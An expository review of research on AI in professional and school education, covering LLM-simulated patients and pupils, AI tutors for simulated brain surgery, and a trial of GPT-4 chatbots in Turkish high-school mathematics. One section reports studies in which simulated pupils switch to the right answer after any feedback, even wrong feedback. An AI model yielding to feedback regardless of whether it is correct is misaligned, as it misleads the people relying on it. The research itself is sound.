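Twelve medical students in their clinical years each worked through two cases in MedEasy and then discussed them with the researchers. One called the simulated patient "very ideal" and said the system lacked patients who speak in dialect, let relatives do the talking, answer indirectly or hold things back. Another remarked that "real patients will not answer whatever you ask so clearly", and a third noticed that the patient sometimes used medical terms, against its instructions.

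Some of the students' difficulties came from the software around the patient. One student couldn't find a treatment on the menu and couldn't tell whether it was the wrong choice or the developers had left it out. Another couldn't tell whether they had phrased a question badly or the program had failed to recognise it. Such a student may learn to word questions for the program, which is of no use with a patient. Another student said that physical examination meant opening a menu and reading a report. The students still valued MedEasy for rehearsing the order of a consultation before they went into the clinic.

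Students make some of the same complaints about human actors. For *It Talks Like a Patient, But Feels Different*, Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 other students, mostly about patients played by people. One said that actors "answer too easily or become deliberately vague", and others felt that predictable answers turned the interview into a game. The students wanted AI patients to follow clear rules, such as showing jaundice at once but revealing less obvious facts only when asked. Neither study measured what the students had learned.

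### Adding emotion and resistance

A patient who has just heard bad news may be calm, then break down, then ask a practical question. Most simulated patients stay in one mood. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) tried to make the mood shift in *EmoPatient*, which simulates patients with advanced cancer. After each exchange, a second model estimates how strong the patient's emotion is and how well the patient is keeping control, each from 1 to 5. It then sets targets for the next reply and adds a short instruction about tone.

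The researchers tested the system on 20 patients in conversations of 15 turns. GPT-4o-mini played the doctor, and GPT-5-mini scored how strongly each of four reactions appeared, from 1 (absent) to 5 (strongly present). When GPT-4o-mini also played the patient, the average scores were:

| Reaction | Ordinary patient | Fixed instruction to show emotion | Emotion set turn by turn |
|---|---|---|---|
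| Shock | 2.45 | 3.03 | 3.70 |
| Fear | 3.43 | 3.92 | 4.08 |
| Emotional breakdown | 2.00 | 2.72 | 3.52 |
| Mixed feelings | 3.35 | 3.40 | 3.62 |

Three other models gave mostly similar results, though with Gemini 2.5 Flash the score for mixed feelings was lower than the ordinary patient's. The system also raised the scores of patients with a distrustful personality.

Wu and colleagues call these scores emotional realism, but the scale gives higher scores to stronger emotion, so a patient who broke down in every sentence would score 5 for breakdown. The ten-model comparison found that models already showed more fear and sadness than people did. The two results may not conflict, because talking about a cough is different from hearing that you are dying. Nobody compared EmoPatient with recordings of real cancer patients, and no doctor rated it. A student who practised only on its most distressed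 patients might expect tears and overlook someone who takes the news quietly.

There is even less evidence on resistance. Mohta and colleagues describe their system of trust and hidden facts as work in progress and have not yet reported results.

### Pupils who are wrong only until corrected

Trainee teachers need practice in working out why a pupil is wrong. For example, a girl might think that 82 − 25 is 63 because she subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column. Telling her to try again will not help much if she still believes in her method. The teacher has to discover the method and show her why it fails.

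A language model can play this girl convincingly for one answer, but problems start when the teacher replies. The model has been trained to give correct and helpful answers, and the girl's misconception exists only as an instruction. Once the teacher objects, the model can work out 57 by itself, even if the teacher has explained nothing. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the underlying problem the "competence paradox".

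Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, measured how readily seven models gave in. Each model played a pupil who had just given a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, and then received one of three kinds of feedback. Targeted feedback addressed the misconception behind the answer. Misaligned feedback addressed a different misconception, and generic feedback said only that the answer was wrong. If T, M and G are the shares of cases in which the pupil switched to the right answer after each kind, then:

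selective flip score = T − (M + G) / 2

The score would be 1 for a pupil who changed their answer only after targeted feedback, and 0 for one who did so after any feedback. On arithmetic problems, the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, changed its answer in 96% of cases after targeted feedback, 94% after misaligned feedback and 93% after generic feedback. Its score was 0.96 − (0.94 + 0.93) / 2, or about 0.02. No model scored above 0.14, even when the instructions encouraged it to consider whether the feedback fitted its reasoning. The weaker models scored slightly higher, apparently because they could not always solve the problem unaided.

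A trainee who gave the wrong explanation would see the simulated pupil understand it nine times out of ten. The trainee might conclude that there is no need to diagnose a pupil's confusion, or that the explanation was a good one, and use it on a child who then stays just as confused. This is again an inference, because no teachers took part.

The test was also severe in two ways. The researchers gave the models the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, which a developer of training software would normally spell out. And they did not compare the models with real pupils, some of whom do correct themselves when told an answer is wrong.

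Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied simulated pupils with explicit misconceptions in conversations with real teachers and trainees. They chose 130 transcripts that each contained at least one departure from the pupil's profile, so the study can't show how common such departures are. Most departures made the pupil too capable. In a subtraction exercise, 67% of them involved knowledge or methods that the pupil should not have had. In another 12%, the pupil recognised the misconception or learned from the lesson despite instructions not to.

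Xu and colleagues then tested five model configurations on the remarks that had triggered these slips. GPT-5.3-chat, which had played the pupil in the subtraction exercise, slipped again 62% of the time when given the remark as a single question, and 70% to 90% of the time when the earlier conversation was included, depending on how the researchers presented the conversation. A developer who tests a simulated pupil with isolated questions will therefore probably overestimate how well it stays in character.

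More capable models generally slipped less in this study, the reverse of what Do and colleagues found. This may be because the models were given a description of the misconception, and stronger models follow instructions better. The choice of cases may also have contributed, since GPT-5.3-chat had already failed on every one.

### Comparisons with real pupils

Real tutoring records show how far ordinary role-play is from a child. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, used about 1,900 online conversations between tutors and middle-school pupils, and asked models to write the pupil's next message. When the real pupil had made a mistake, GPT-4.1 with simple instructions made the same one only 2.2% of the time. Even with a summary that gave away how the pupil would behave, it managed just 19%. The pupils wrote about four words a message, while GPT-4.1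 wrote 11 even when it had a real conversation to copy from. (No method could score 100%, because children are not that predictable.)

Role-played pupils also differ too little from one another. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) compares them with real weak, average and strong students on three sets of questions. On one set, the real groups answered 22%, 39% and 61% correctly, whereas a model that simply played each student scored 83% for all three groups. A trainee teaching a class of such pupils would have no struggling pupils to help.

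Additional training helps models imitate students. The system in *HACHIMI-II*, which predicts the student's errors before it writes a reply, scored 15%, 39% and 68% on the same questions. In one example, the trained system made the same mistake as a real student, expanding 3(n − 4) as 3n − 4, while four simpler methods gave the correct expansion. Do and colleagues trained a small model on examples of pupils who changed their answers only when given the right explanation, and its selective flip score on arithmetic rose by 0.56.

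Another approach is to withhold information from the model, much as the patient simulators do. *BEAGLE* (2026) separates the part that plans a solution from the part that carries it out, so that the second part can't correct a bad plan. The same type of error came back in 86% of its runs, compared with 8% for an ordinary model. But a simulated pupil must also be able to learn, because one that never could would teach a trainee that good explanations are useless.

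### How the pupil changes the teacher

There is some direct evidence that trainees adapt to a simulated pupil. In *Developing Authentic Simulated Learners for Mathematics Teacher Learning* (2026), Cao, Nguyen and colleagues had 15 trainee teachers talk to "Josh", a simulated pupil aged about ten who has to find a fraction between 2/3 and 7/8. Trainees complained that Josh was "talking too much" and "being too smart", and said this affected their attempts to draw out his thinking.

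The researchers then built three improved versions, and five trainees and three education researchers tested all three. The version trained mostly on real pupils' words gave short answers, like a child with little interest. Its answers prompted open questions such as "How did you do it?" but gave the teacher little reasoning to build on. The other two versions explained more, which encouraged questions about why a method would work. Three of the eight testers said they had moved towards simply telling Josh what to do when he seemed very unsure. Most testers found the brief version natural, but the group preferred one of the more talkative ones.

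A simulated pupil can also fail to reward good teaching. *TutorUp* (2025) trains online tutors with simulated pupils who have lost interest. Its users chose more appropriate strategies than people who used a simpler system, but their pupils did not become reliably more engaged. The developers had left the language model to determine how a pupil's interest should respond to the tutor.

Hu, Tong and Xu (2025), in *A Multi-Agent Psychological Simulation System for Human Behavior Modeling*, propose making such responses explicit. Their simulated pupil has several inner voices, including anxiety about mathematics and belief in his own ability, which argue before he speaks. Encouragement strengthens one voice and calms another, and the trainee can read the argument afterwards. The design is easy to inspect, but the pupil responds to encouragement because the designers built him on a theory that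 predicts this. A trainee who sees encouragement work has learned what the theory predicts, which may not hold for a particular child.

### Greater realism and better professionals

None of these studies tested whether a more realistic patient or pupil produces a better clinician or teacher. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues warn against treating resemblance to human dialogue as evidence that a simulated patient is suitable for teaching. They did not check their scores against clinicians' or learners' judgement.

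The available evidence of benefit is for practice as a whole, not for making the simulation more lifelike. The SOPHIE trial compared an AI patient with reading, not with a less lifelike patient. Wu and colleagues cite randomised research that reports better clinical decisions after practice with simulated patients.

Cutting a simulated patient's replies from 40 words to 13 brings them closer to human speech, but students may learn little from the shorter replies if the patient still gives the answer no matter what they ask.

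## An AI tutor for simulated brain surgery

An AI tutor needs to correct the right things but, unlike a simulated patient or pupil, doesn't need to give lifelike replies. Researchers at McGill University in Montreal used machine learning to select four measures for a tutor to correct in simulated brain surgery. Medical students who practised with the tutor improved on most of these, but dozens of other measures also changed. The students did less damage to healthy brain tissue than untutored students but removed the tumour more slowly.

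### How a classifier chose the lessons

In *The Virtual Operative Assistant*, Mirchi, Bissonnette and colleagues (2020) describe how they built the tutor. The trainee works on NeuroVR, a virtual reality simulator with two handles that push back as tissue would. The trainee uses an aspirator in the dominant hand to remove tissue by suction, and bipolar forceps in the other to lift the membrane covering the brain and seal bleeding vessels. The aim is to remove the whole tumour with as little bleeding and damage to healthy tissue as possible.

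Fifty people performed this operation. The researchers classed 28 of them as skilled (14 neurosurgeons, 4 fellows and 10 senior trainees) and 22 as novices (10 junior trainees and 12 medical students). From the simulator's recordings they calculated 270 measures of each performance, such as the force on an instrument or the speed of a hand. They then chose the lessons like this:

1. A selection program added and removed measures, looking for the set that best separated the skilled group from the novices. Four measures remained.
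2. The researchers put the four on a common scale by subtracting the average from each person's value and dividing by the standard deviation. A person at the average gets 0, and a person one standard deviation above it gets 1.
3. A classifier called a linear support vector machine gave each measure a weight.

The resulting formula has this form:

score = b − 1.49d − 0.60f − 0.51r − 0.27a

Here d is the average distance between the tips of the two instruments, f is the greatest force on the forceps, r is the rate of bleeding and a is the acceleration of the forceps. The constant b is set so that a positive score means "skilled" and a negative one "novice". A student loses 1.49 points if the instruments are one standard deviation further apart than average, but only 0.27 if the forceps accelerate one standard deviation more than average.

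The researchers tested the classifier by leaving out one person at a time, training it on the other 49 and using it to classify the person left out. It classified 46 of the 50 correctly and the other four, all novices, as skilled. This result may overstate its accuracy, because with 270 candidate measures and only 50 people, some measures will separate the groups by chance. Leaving people out fully guards against this only if the researchers also reselect the measures each time.

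The tutor gives feedback after each operation, in two stages. Students must reach the skilled standard on bleeding and force before they move on to instrument distance and acceleration. Experienced neurosurgeons chose this order to put safety first, although the classifier gave the most weight to instrument distance. A student who doesn't meet the standard on a measure gets spoken and written advice and a video.

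### Signs of expertise and causes of expertise

A measure can identify experts without being the cause of their skill. Experienced typists rarely look at the keyboard, so a classifier could pick them out by their eye movements. But they look away because they already know where the keys are, and a beginner who stops looking will make more mistakes.

The distance between the instruments could be a sign of this kind. A surgeon who has decided where to cut, and expects bleeding there, will naturally have both instruments in the same place. But a student could score like a surgeon on this measure just by keeping the tips together, without knowing where to cut next.

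The selection method can also leave out skills that matter, because it keeps a measure only if the measure makes the classification more accurate. If surgeons both use less force and remove tumour faster, force alone may be enough to identify them. The method would then drop speed, and the curriculum would not teach it.

All four weights are negative, so lower values always score better, and none of the four measures records how much tumour the student removes. Someone who held both instruments still, close together and just above the brain would score perfectly. No student would do this, since all had been told to remove the tumour, but whenever a student had to choose between working faster and working more gently, the feedback favoured working gently.

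### Seventy students, three kinds of teaching

In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2022) tested whether the four measures are worth teaching. They randomly assigned 70 medical students without surgical experience to three groups. All the students removed a simulated tumour five times, with five minutes for each attempt, and then did a longer and more realistic operation. Between attempts, 23 students received feedback from the AI tutor. Another 24 received feedback from one of two senior surgical trainees, who had watched the operation remotely on a screen and followed a script for the discussion. The remaining 23 received no feedback and used the time to reflect.

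A second AI system, the Intelligent Continuous Expertise Monitoring System (ICEMS), rated each student's performance every 0.2 seconds on a scale from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert), and the average became the student's score. Experts who did not know which group a student was in also rated videos of the realistic operation from 1 to 7 on a standard form for surgical skill.

| Average result | AI tutor | Remote instructor | No feedback |
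|---|---|---|---|
| AI score, first practice operation | −0.57 | −0.60 | −0.53 |
| AI score, fifth practice operation | 0.14 | −0.62 | −0.56 |
| Experts' rating, realistic operation | 4.63 | 4.40 | 3.86 |

Only the AI-tutored students improved on the AI score, and they improved greatly. They also had the highest AI score in the realistic operation, 0.53 points above the instructors' students. The experts' overall ratings did not differ significantly among the three groups. Compared with students who received no feedback, both taught groups were rated higher on some parts of the form, such as care with tissue, but only the instructors' students were significantly better at handling instruments.

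The tutor saved instructors about 53 hours. Of its 23 students, 22 said they would prefer to learn from both an AI and a person, and the other preferred the AI alone.

### Fifty-two other changes

In *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies* (2023), Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues in the McGill group looked at what else the tutor had changed. They compared the first and fifth practice operations of the 46 students who had used the tutor or received no feedback. They examined 180 of the 270 measures, leaving out those on suctioning blood.

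They used expert benchmarks to judge whether a change was an improvement. An expert benchmark is the range of scores that experts achieve on a measure, used as a target for trainees. Here, the range extended from one standard deviation below to one above the average score of 14 neurosurgeons who had performed the same operation.

In the tutored group, 62 measures changed significantly. Ten of these also changed in the group without feedback, so 52 changed only with the tutor. The table shows some of the main differences between the two groups at the end of practice, each as a percentage of the surgeons' average on that measure.

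| Measure | Tutored students compared with untutored ones | Tutored students' position relative to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of removing healthy tissue | 76% lower | Within it |
| Greatest distance between instruments | 97% lower | Within it |
| Greatest change in force on the forceps | 46% lower | Below it |
| Speed of the dominant hand | 48% lower | Below it |
| Acceleration of the dominant hand | 35% lower | Below it |
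| Rate of removing tumour | 32% lower | Below it |

The surgeons moved their dominant hands at an average of 13.5 millimetres a second, with a standard deviation of 2. The tutored students moved theirs 6.5 millimetres a second slower than the untutored students did, a difference of more than three times the surgeons' standard deviation.

The tumour result arose because the students without feedback got faster with practice, while the tutored students neither sped up nor slowed down significantly from their first operation to their fifth. The untutored students also became more careless, removing healthy tissue at a higher rate than when they started. The tutor taught students to take more care, but it seems to have kept them from getting faster.

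The tutor had given advice only about the non-dominant hand. Fazlollahi and colleagues suggest that concentrating on that hand may change how the brain controls the dominant one. A simpler, mechanical explanation is that the aspirator can't move far or fast without breaking one of two rules: the instrument tips have to stay close together, and the forceps must not accelerate. Nobody has tested either explanation.

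The form of the feedback may also have contributed. It came after the operation and pointed only towards less force and less acceleration. A surgeon might tell a student to slow down near a blood vessel and speed up again in the middle of the tumour. A student who is told after each attempt only to reduce force and acceleration is likely to do so throughout the operation.

### Was slower worse?

The 52 measures probably reflect a much smaller number of real changes in how the students worked, because many of the measures overlap. The greatest distance between the instruments is closely related to the average distance, which the tutor taught, and the slower hand was counted both over the whole operation and during tumour removal. Some of the results may also be due to chance. Fazlollahi and colleagues tested 180 measures in each group at the usual 5% level and did not correct for the number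 of tests, because they did not want to miss real effects. If nothing had changed, about 180 × 0.05 = 9 measures per group would still have come out as significant. The tutored group had 62, so chance can't plausibly explain most of them.

The rule for counting is also weak. A measure was one of the 52 if its change was significant in the tutored group but not in the other. If a measure fell by the same amount in both groups, with a p-value of 0.04 in the tutored group and 0.06 in the other, it would count as an effect of the tutor. The two most important results don't satisfy the rule. Damage to healthy tissue changed significantly in both groups, in opposite directions, and the rate of tumour removal did not change significantly in the tutored group.

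Those two results, and the slower dominant hand, rest on much stronger evidence than the count of 52. Each comes from a direct comparison of the groups at the end of practice, with a p-value below 0.001. A strict correction for 180 tests would require a p-value below about 0.0003, and the published figures are not precise enough to show whether these results would pass.

It is harder to decide whether the slower work was a wrong lesson. The experts who had rated the videos without knowing the groups scored the tutored students 1.35 points higher out of 7 for economy of movement. A student can work slowly without wasting movements, so this rating doesn't necessarily contradict the simulator's measures. The experts also watched the realistic operation, while the measures of speed came from the practice one, and the students may have worked differently in the two.

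A benchmark alone doesn't show whether a student performed well. If surgeons' scores follow a bell curve, about a third of surgeons fall more than one standard deviation from the group's average. Falling below that range can also be good or bad. The tutored students applied force more steadily than the benchmark and moved more slowly. The researchers used ideas about surgery, rather than the scores themselves, to judge the steadier force safer and the slower movement a loss.

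Slow work arguably suits a beginner. The surgeons in the benchmark had a median of 12.5 years in practice, and a student who copies their speed without their precision could do a lot of damage, as the untutored group began to do. If both rates cover the whole operation, the tutored students spared about 1.45 cubic millimetres of healthy tissue for every extra cubic millimetre of tumour they left behind, compared with the untutored students. That seems a good trade-off for someone in the first two years of medical school, provided that they speed up later.

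However, the students may not speed up. Their habit of holding back could last, and in a real operation, leaving tumour behind or keeping the patient under anaesthetic longer also does harm. The students practised for a single session with no follow-up, so nobody knows whether the habit lasts. Fazlollahi and colleagues conclude that experts should weigh the gains and losses before a school adopts such a tutor. That is sensible, but experts can do so only if someone has measured what the tutor doesn't teach.

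### A tutor that interrupts

The McGill group next turned ICEMS, the scoring system from the 2022 trial, into a tutor. It tracks five measures during the operation: the risk of bleeding, the risk of injuring healthy tissue, the force on each of the two instruments, and the distance between them. One neural network assesses overall skill, and five others assess the separate measures. A student who differs from the predicted expert level by more than one standard deviation for at least a second hears an instruction.

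This design corrects some faults of the older tutor. It advises the student at the moment of the mistake, and it can warn about too little force on the forceps as well as too much, so less force is no longer always better. But it still doesn't measure how much tumour the student has removed. In *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills*, Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that a trainee may handle the instruments correctly without removing enough tumour.

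The trial randomly assigned 97 students to three groups. One group of 33 received spoken instructions from the AI during practice and video clips of their errors afterwards. Another 32 had a senior surgical trainee beside them who could explain the operation and demonstrate techniques. After each operation, the remaining 32 saw only how their results compared with expert benchmarks.

By the fifth practice operation, the AI group scored 0.33 points higher than the instructor's group on the scale from −1 to 1. But students were still receiving instructions during that operation, so the scores measure how well they worked with help. In the realistic operation, which they did without help, the averages were −0.23 for the AI group, −0.26 for the instructor's group and −0.34 for the benchmark group, and the differences were not significant. The experts' overall ratings were also close, at 4.30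 for the AI group and 4.11 for the instructor's group, but the experts rated the AI group higher on control of bleeding, by 4.9 to 3.7.

Human teaching had side effects too. According to ICEMS, students with an instructor pressed harder with the forceps and put healthy tissue at greater risk than they had at the start. Yilmaz and colleagues point out that an instructor can't see how much force a student is using and may be watching the other hand. What an instructor notices therefore determines what they teach, as the classifier did for the AI tutor.

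### A person with the AI's data

If the AI detects errors that people miss, and people explain errors better, it makes sense to combine the two. Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance* (2025), tested this with 88 students and analysed the results of 87. ICEMS detected the errors in all three groups. The first group heard the AI's instructions in a computer voice. In the second, an instructor beside the student read the same words aloud whenever ICEMS flagged an error. In the third, the instructor saw the same warnings but could respond in his own words.

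Davidovic, Giglio and colleagues later counted the instructions and went back to the simulator's raw measurements in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence-Augmented Human Instruction on Feedback Frequency and Surgical Performance*. They also published the AI's six sentences, which show why it might be hard to learn from. For example, "Careful control of bleeding will improve your performance" identifies the problem but doesn't explain what to do with either hand.

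The table combines averages from the two papers. Students received instructions only in the second to fifth practice operations.

| | AI voice | Instructor reading the AI's words | Instructor using his own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in second operation | 12.8 | 10.2 | 8.5 |
| Instructions in fifth operation | 12.6 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| AI score, realistic operation | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.14 |
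| Force on aspirator, realistic operation (newtons) | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Students with the AI voice needed as many corrections in the fifth operation as in the second, while the number fell by almost half for students with an instructor who could speak freely. In the realistic operation, students with that instructor scored 0.20 points higher than those with the AI voice (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.34) and 0.18 points higher than those who heard the script from a person. All three groups were still on the novice side of the scale.

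The evidence for the instructor's advantage is mixed. In the sixth and last practice operation, which students did without feedback, the three groups' overall scores did not differ significantly, though students whose instructor spoke freely had lower risk scores for bleeding and injury. Giglio and colleagues suggest that tiredness may explain the lack of an overall difference. But the difference did appear in the realistic operation, which came later, when the students were presumably more tired.

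The raw measurements also give less support than the AI score. Davidovic and colleagues compared five measurements from the realistic operation, including the amounts of healthy tissue removed and blood lost. Only the force on the aspirator differed significantly, and only between students taught by the freely speaking instructor and those taught by the AI voice.

The trial also can't separate the benefit of speaking freely from the skill of one teacher, because a single person taught the whole third group while two others read the script to the second. By chance, the third group had more students with some experience of surgical simulators, 5 out of 28 compared with 1 out of 30 in the first, although the groups' scores before teaching were similar.

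The third group, whose instructor spoke freely, reported more emotions such as frustration and fear after the session than the AI group, and found the material more demanding. In an invited commentary, *Intelligent, Human-Centric Delivery Is Needed to Maximize AI*, Pugh, Alikhani and Rodman argue that some difficulty helps people learn durably, and that how students receive feedback matters as much as its accuracy. They also say that students did better with the scripted instructor than with the AI voice, which used identical words, in both the fifth practice operation and the realistic one. This was true of the practice operation, where the difference was 0.23 points, but in the realistic operation it was only 0.03 and not significant.

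An instructor and an AI can also take turns. Davidovic and colleagues describe an earlier crossover trial at the laboratory in which students' performance improved significantly when an expert taught them first and then the AI did. From that trial and their own, Giglio and colleagues conclude that experts should first explain the aims of the operation, then use the AI's error data to guide their feedback in later sessions.

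### Scores from the tutor's own system

Most of the evidence in the AI's favour is partly circular because it comes from the AI's own score. If the score consists of the same measures the tutor corrects, students who follow its advice will score higher whether or not they have become better surgeons.

As a simplified example, suppose that a score is the plain average of 16 measures, each running from −1 to 1. If a tutor teaches four of them and students improve by one point on each, while the other 12 stay the same, the average rises by 4/16 = 0.25. A reader who saw only the score would think the students had become better surgeons in general, although they had improved on only four measures.

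The 2022 trial resembled this example. ICEMS used 16 measures, and Fazlollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the tutor had taught four of them. The real score comes from a neural network rather than an average, so nobody can simply subtract the taught part. The tutored students also improved more than the other groups on eight of the other measures, so the benefit extended beyond the four, though some of the eight may be closely related to the taught ones. The instructors had an advantage on the experts' rating form, because they taught all six of its categories. The tutored students did about as well on that form as the instructors' students, which is better evidence for the tutor than their large lead on the AI score.

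In the 2024 trial the overlap was greater, because the same system taught the students and scored them. The instructors did not know what it was measuring. They were in effect preparing students for an exam without having seen the syllabus, while the AI group had the syllabus read to them during the exam. (The counselling trial had a milder form of this problem.)

The 2025 trial compared teaching methods more fairly. All three groups received corrections based on the same warnings, so the choice of measures did not bias the comparison. But the reported results included no ratings by outside experts, so the trial shows which method best raises the ICEMS score, not whether a surgeon watching the students would have seen any difference.

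Yilmaz and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.22 between the AI score and the experts' average rating, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was statistically significant, but that shows only that it is probably not zero. It doesn't support their suggestion that the score and the ratings might be interchangeable. The experts also barely agreed with each other. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.26, and they gave the same mark hardly more often than chance would produce, so no score could match their ratings closely.

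The trials also have few independent checks. One laboratory built both tutors, developed the score and ran all the trials described so far, and one of its researchers has applied for a patent on the monitoring system. This is common in a young field and does not mean the results are wrong, but a trial by another group with its own measures would be more useful than another from McGill.

### The 2026 meta-analysis

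*Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* (Hanna, Gad and colleagues, June 2026) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies into one estimate. It covered four studies and 268 participants. Three were the McGill trials of 2022, 2024 and 2025. In the fourth, from Taiwan, interns were taught to stitch artificial skin.

When the studies were combined, trainees taught by the AI tutor scored 0.25 points higher on the AI score than those taught by experts, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.25 to 0.76, so the true difference could well be zero. Results also varied between studies far more than chance would explain. The apparent advantage came entirely from the 2022 trial, and without it the difference was 0.00.

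Experts rated students who had used AI 0.20 points higher on a seven-point scale, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.39. Hanna and colleagues doubt that anyone would notice a difference this small, and they rate the certainty of the result as low. The study from Taiwan, which had a high risk of bias, supplied 80% of the weight, and leaving out any one study made the result non-significant. Students with AI tutoring also reported slightly more mental effort unrelated to the task itself, such as working out what an instruction meant.

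The comparison on the AI score also seems to leave out the students who beat the AI tutor, whose instructor could speak freely. Judging by the number of participants, the "expert instruction" group that Hanna and colleagues took from the 2025 trial was the one whose instructors read out the AI's sentences. A result of 0.00 therefore doesn't mean that an AI tutor is as good as an expert who has the AI's data and can teach freely. Hanna and colleagues discuss the omitted group's results elsewhere in the paper, and recommend that AI support instructors rather than replace them.

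### From the simulator to the operating room

Neither the McGill trials nor the other study in the meta-analysis measured performance in the operating room. The "realistic" operation took place on the same simulator as the practice, about an hour after the students first picked up the instruments, so it tests whether they can apply what they just learned to a harder simulated case. There is evidence that practice on surgical simulators can improve performance in real operations, but that evidence doesn't show that a tutor's choice of measures does. The McGill researchers are preparing studies on calf brains, which would at least replace the simulated tissue with real tissue.

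In *Impact of an AI-based laparoscopic cholecystectomy coaching program on the surgical performance*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested another kind of AI-assisted teaching, with surgeons operating on real patients. Eighteen inexperienced surgeons in China each removed five gallbladders by keyhole surgery. After each operation, half of the surgeons received 30 minutes of online coaching from an experienced surgeon, who used a report that an AI system had produced from the video. The other half spent the same time studying by themselves.

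Two experienced surgeons rated the operations. The coached group's median score rose from 31 to 40 and the other group's from 34 to 38, and the difference at the end was significant. The clearest gain was in a safety step. Before cutting anything, surgeons should expose the area well enough to be sure which structures lead to the gallbladder. One of the nine coached surgeons achieved this at first, and seven did by the fifth operation. In the other group, the number rose from none to one. Complications during surgery did not differ significantly between the groups.

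These surgeons also spent more time doing nothing with their instruments, which nobody seems to have intended. Their median idle time rose from 411 seconds per operation to 700, while the other group's did not change significantly. These surgeons may have been stopping to check the anatomy, which would be a good habit, or they may have become hesitant. As with the slower students in Montreal, the times alone don't show which.

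The trial shows that teaching based on AI analysis can improve real operations, but a human coach did the tutoring and chose what to discuss and how to put it. The trial compared this coaching with private study rather than with coaching that didn't use an AI report, so much or all of the benefit could have come from half an hour with an experienced surgeon.

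## Chatbot tutors in school mathematics

Unlike the surgical tutors in Montreal, which could only comment on what a student did with the instruments, a chatbot can solve a mathematics problem for the pupil, and usually will if asked. In a large experiment in a Turkish high school, pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot scored much higher on practice problems than pupils who had only their books, but then did worse than them in an exam taken without the chatbot.

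### Three ways to practise

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports on this experiment, which involved nearly a thousand pupils in the autumn of 2023. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in 2025. According to an earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, about fifty classes in three grades had four 90-minute sessions each, covering some 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic the class had already met. The pupils then worked through practice problems and finally sat an exam without books, laptops or AI. Every exam problem had a practice problem on the same idea, and the practice and the exam both counted towards pupils' grades.

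Only the practice differed between classes. The main analysis covers 839 pupils, whose classes the researchers had assigned to one of three conditions:

1. In the control group, 320 pupils had their textbooks and notes but no AI.
2. Another 242 pupils also had a chat window running on OpenAI's GPT-4. Its instructions were to help the pupil solve the problem and to follow the pupil's instructions carefully.
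3. The remaining 277 had the same chat window, but its instructions were to give hints and never the full solution. They also included teachers' notes on each problem.

The table gives scores out of 100. Each AI group's score is the control group's average plus the estimated effect of the AI.

| | No AI | Ordinary chatbot | Hint-giving tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice problems, with any AI available | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
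| Exam, without AI | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

Practice scores were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127% higher with the hint-giving tutor. In the exam, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group. Because the control group's score was low, this was a loss of 5.4 points out of 100, or about 0.19 standard deviations, a small effect. A simpler comparison the researchers had planned in advance gives a loss of 3.5 points. The hint-giving tutor made no clear difference to exam scores.

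Pupils learned less from an hour with the ordinary chatbot than the control group did from an hour of practice with a textbook. The experiment had no test before the practice and no group that skipped it, so it can't establish negative transfer, although it is often cited as proof that AI made pupils worse at mathematics.

### Copied answers or absorbed mistakes

The chatbot could have done harm if pupils had copied its answers and so missed the practice, or if they had believed its mistakes and repeated them in the exam.

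The researchers asked the ordinary chatbot "What is the answer?", the pupils' most common request, ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It answered correctly 51% of the time. In 42% of its answers the method was wrong, and in 8% the method was right but the arithmetic was wrong.

If pupils had absorbed these mistakes, they should have done worst on exam problems that matched the practice problems the chatbot usually got wrong. Bastani and colleagues tested this with a regression. Let L be the share of the chatbot's answers to a practice problem that used a wrong method, and A the share with an arithmetic error. The estimated effect of the chatbot on the matching exam problem, in points out of 100, was:

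effect = −3.5 − 2.9L − 9.9A

With the average error rates, this comes to −3.5 − 2.9 × 0.42 − 9.9 × 0.08 = −5.5, almost exactly the overall loss. Students would have lost about 3.5 points even with a chatbot that was never wrong, and its mistakes would account for the other two.

None of the three numbers in the formula is statistically significant at the 5% level. For a problem on which the chatbot always used a wrong method, the data are compatible with the error having any effect from a loss of about 11 points to a gain of 5. Bastani and colleagues conclude that copying was the main cause. Their evidence favours copying but does not rule out some harm from the chatbot's mistakes.

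The practice scores support them more strongly. The chatbot's mistakes lowered these scores substantially, and its arithmetic slips did about as much harm as its wrong methods. High-school pupils who were following the working should have caught many of the slips. The chat records also suggest copying. In the first session, 38% of pupils' opening messages to the ordinary chatbot repeated the question, 29% asked for the answer and 8% asked for help. By the fourth session, 36% asked for the answer.

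Still, the researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot but not how pupils used it, so the pupils who copied most may have been those who would have learned least anyway. For this reason, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which reviews this and similar trials, calls the explanation "plausible but not directly established".

### How the hint-giving tutor worked

Both chatbots ran on the same model, so the difference lay entirely in the text that the model received before the pupil's first message. One practice problem was to find the equation of the line through the point (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. For this problem, the hint-giving tutor had roughly these instructions:

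1. Ask the pupil to show their work and say where they are stuck, and give no help until they have.
2. If they have not started, ask what they know about the slopes of parallel lines.
3. Give as little information as possible at first and more if they still struggle, but never the full solution.
4. If the pupil says that the slope of the original line is 2, warn them that the equation is not in the form that lets them read the slope off directly.
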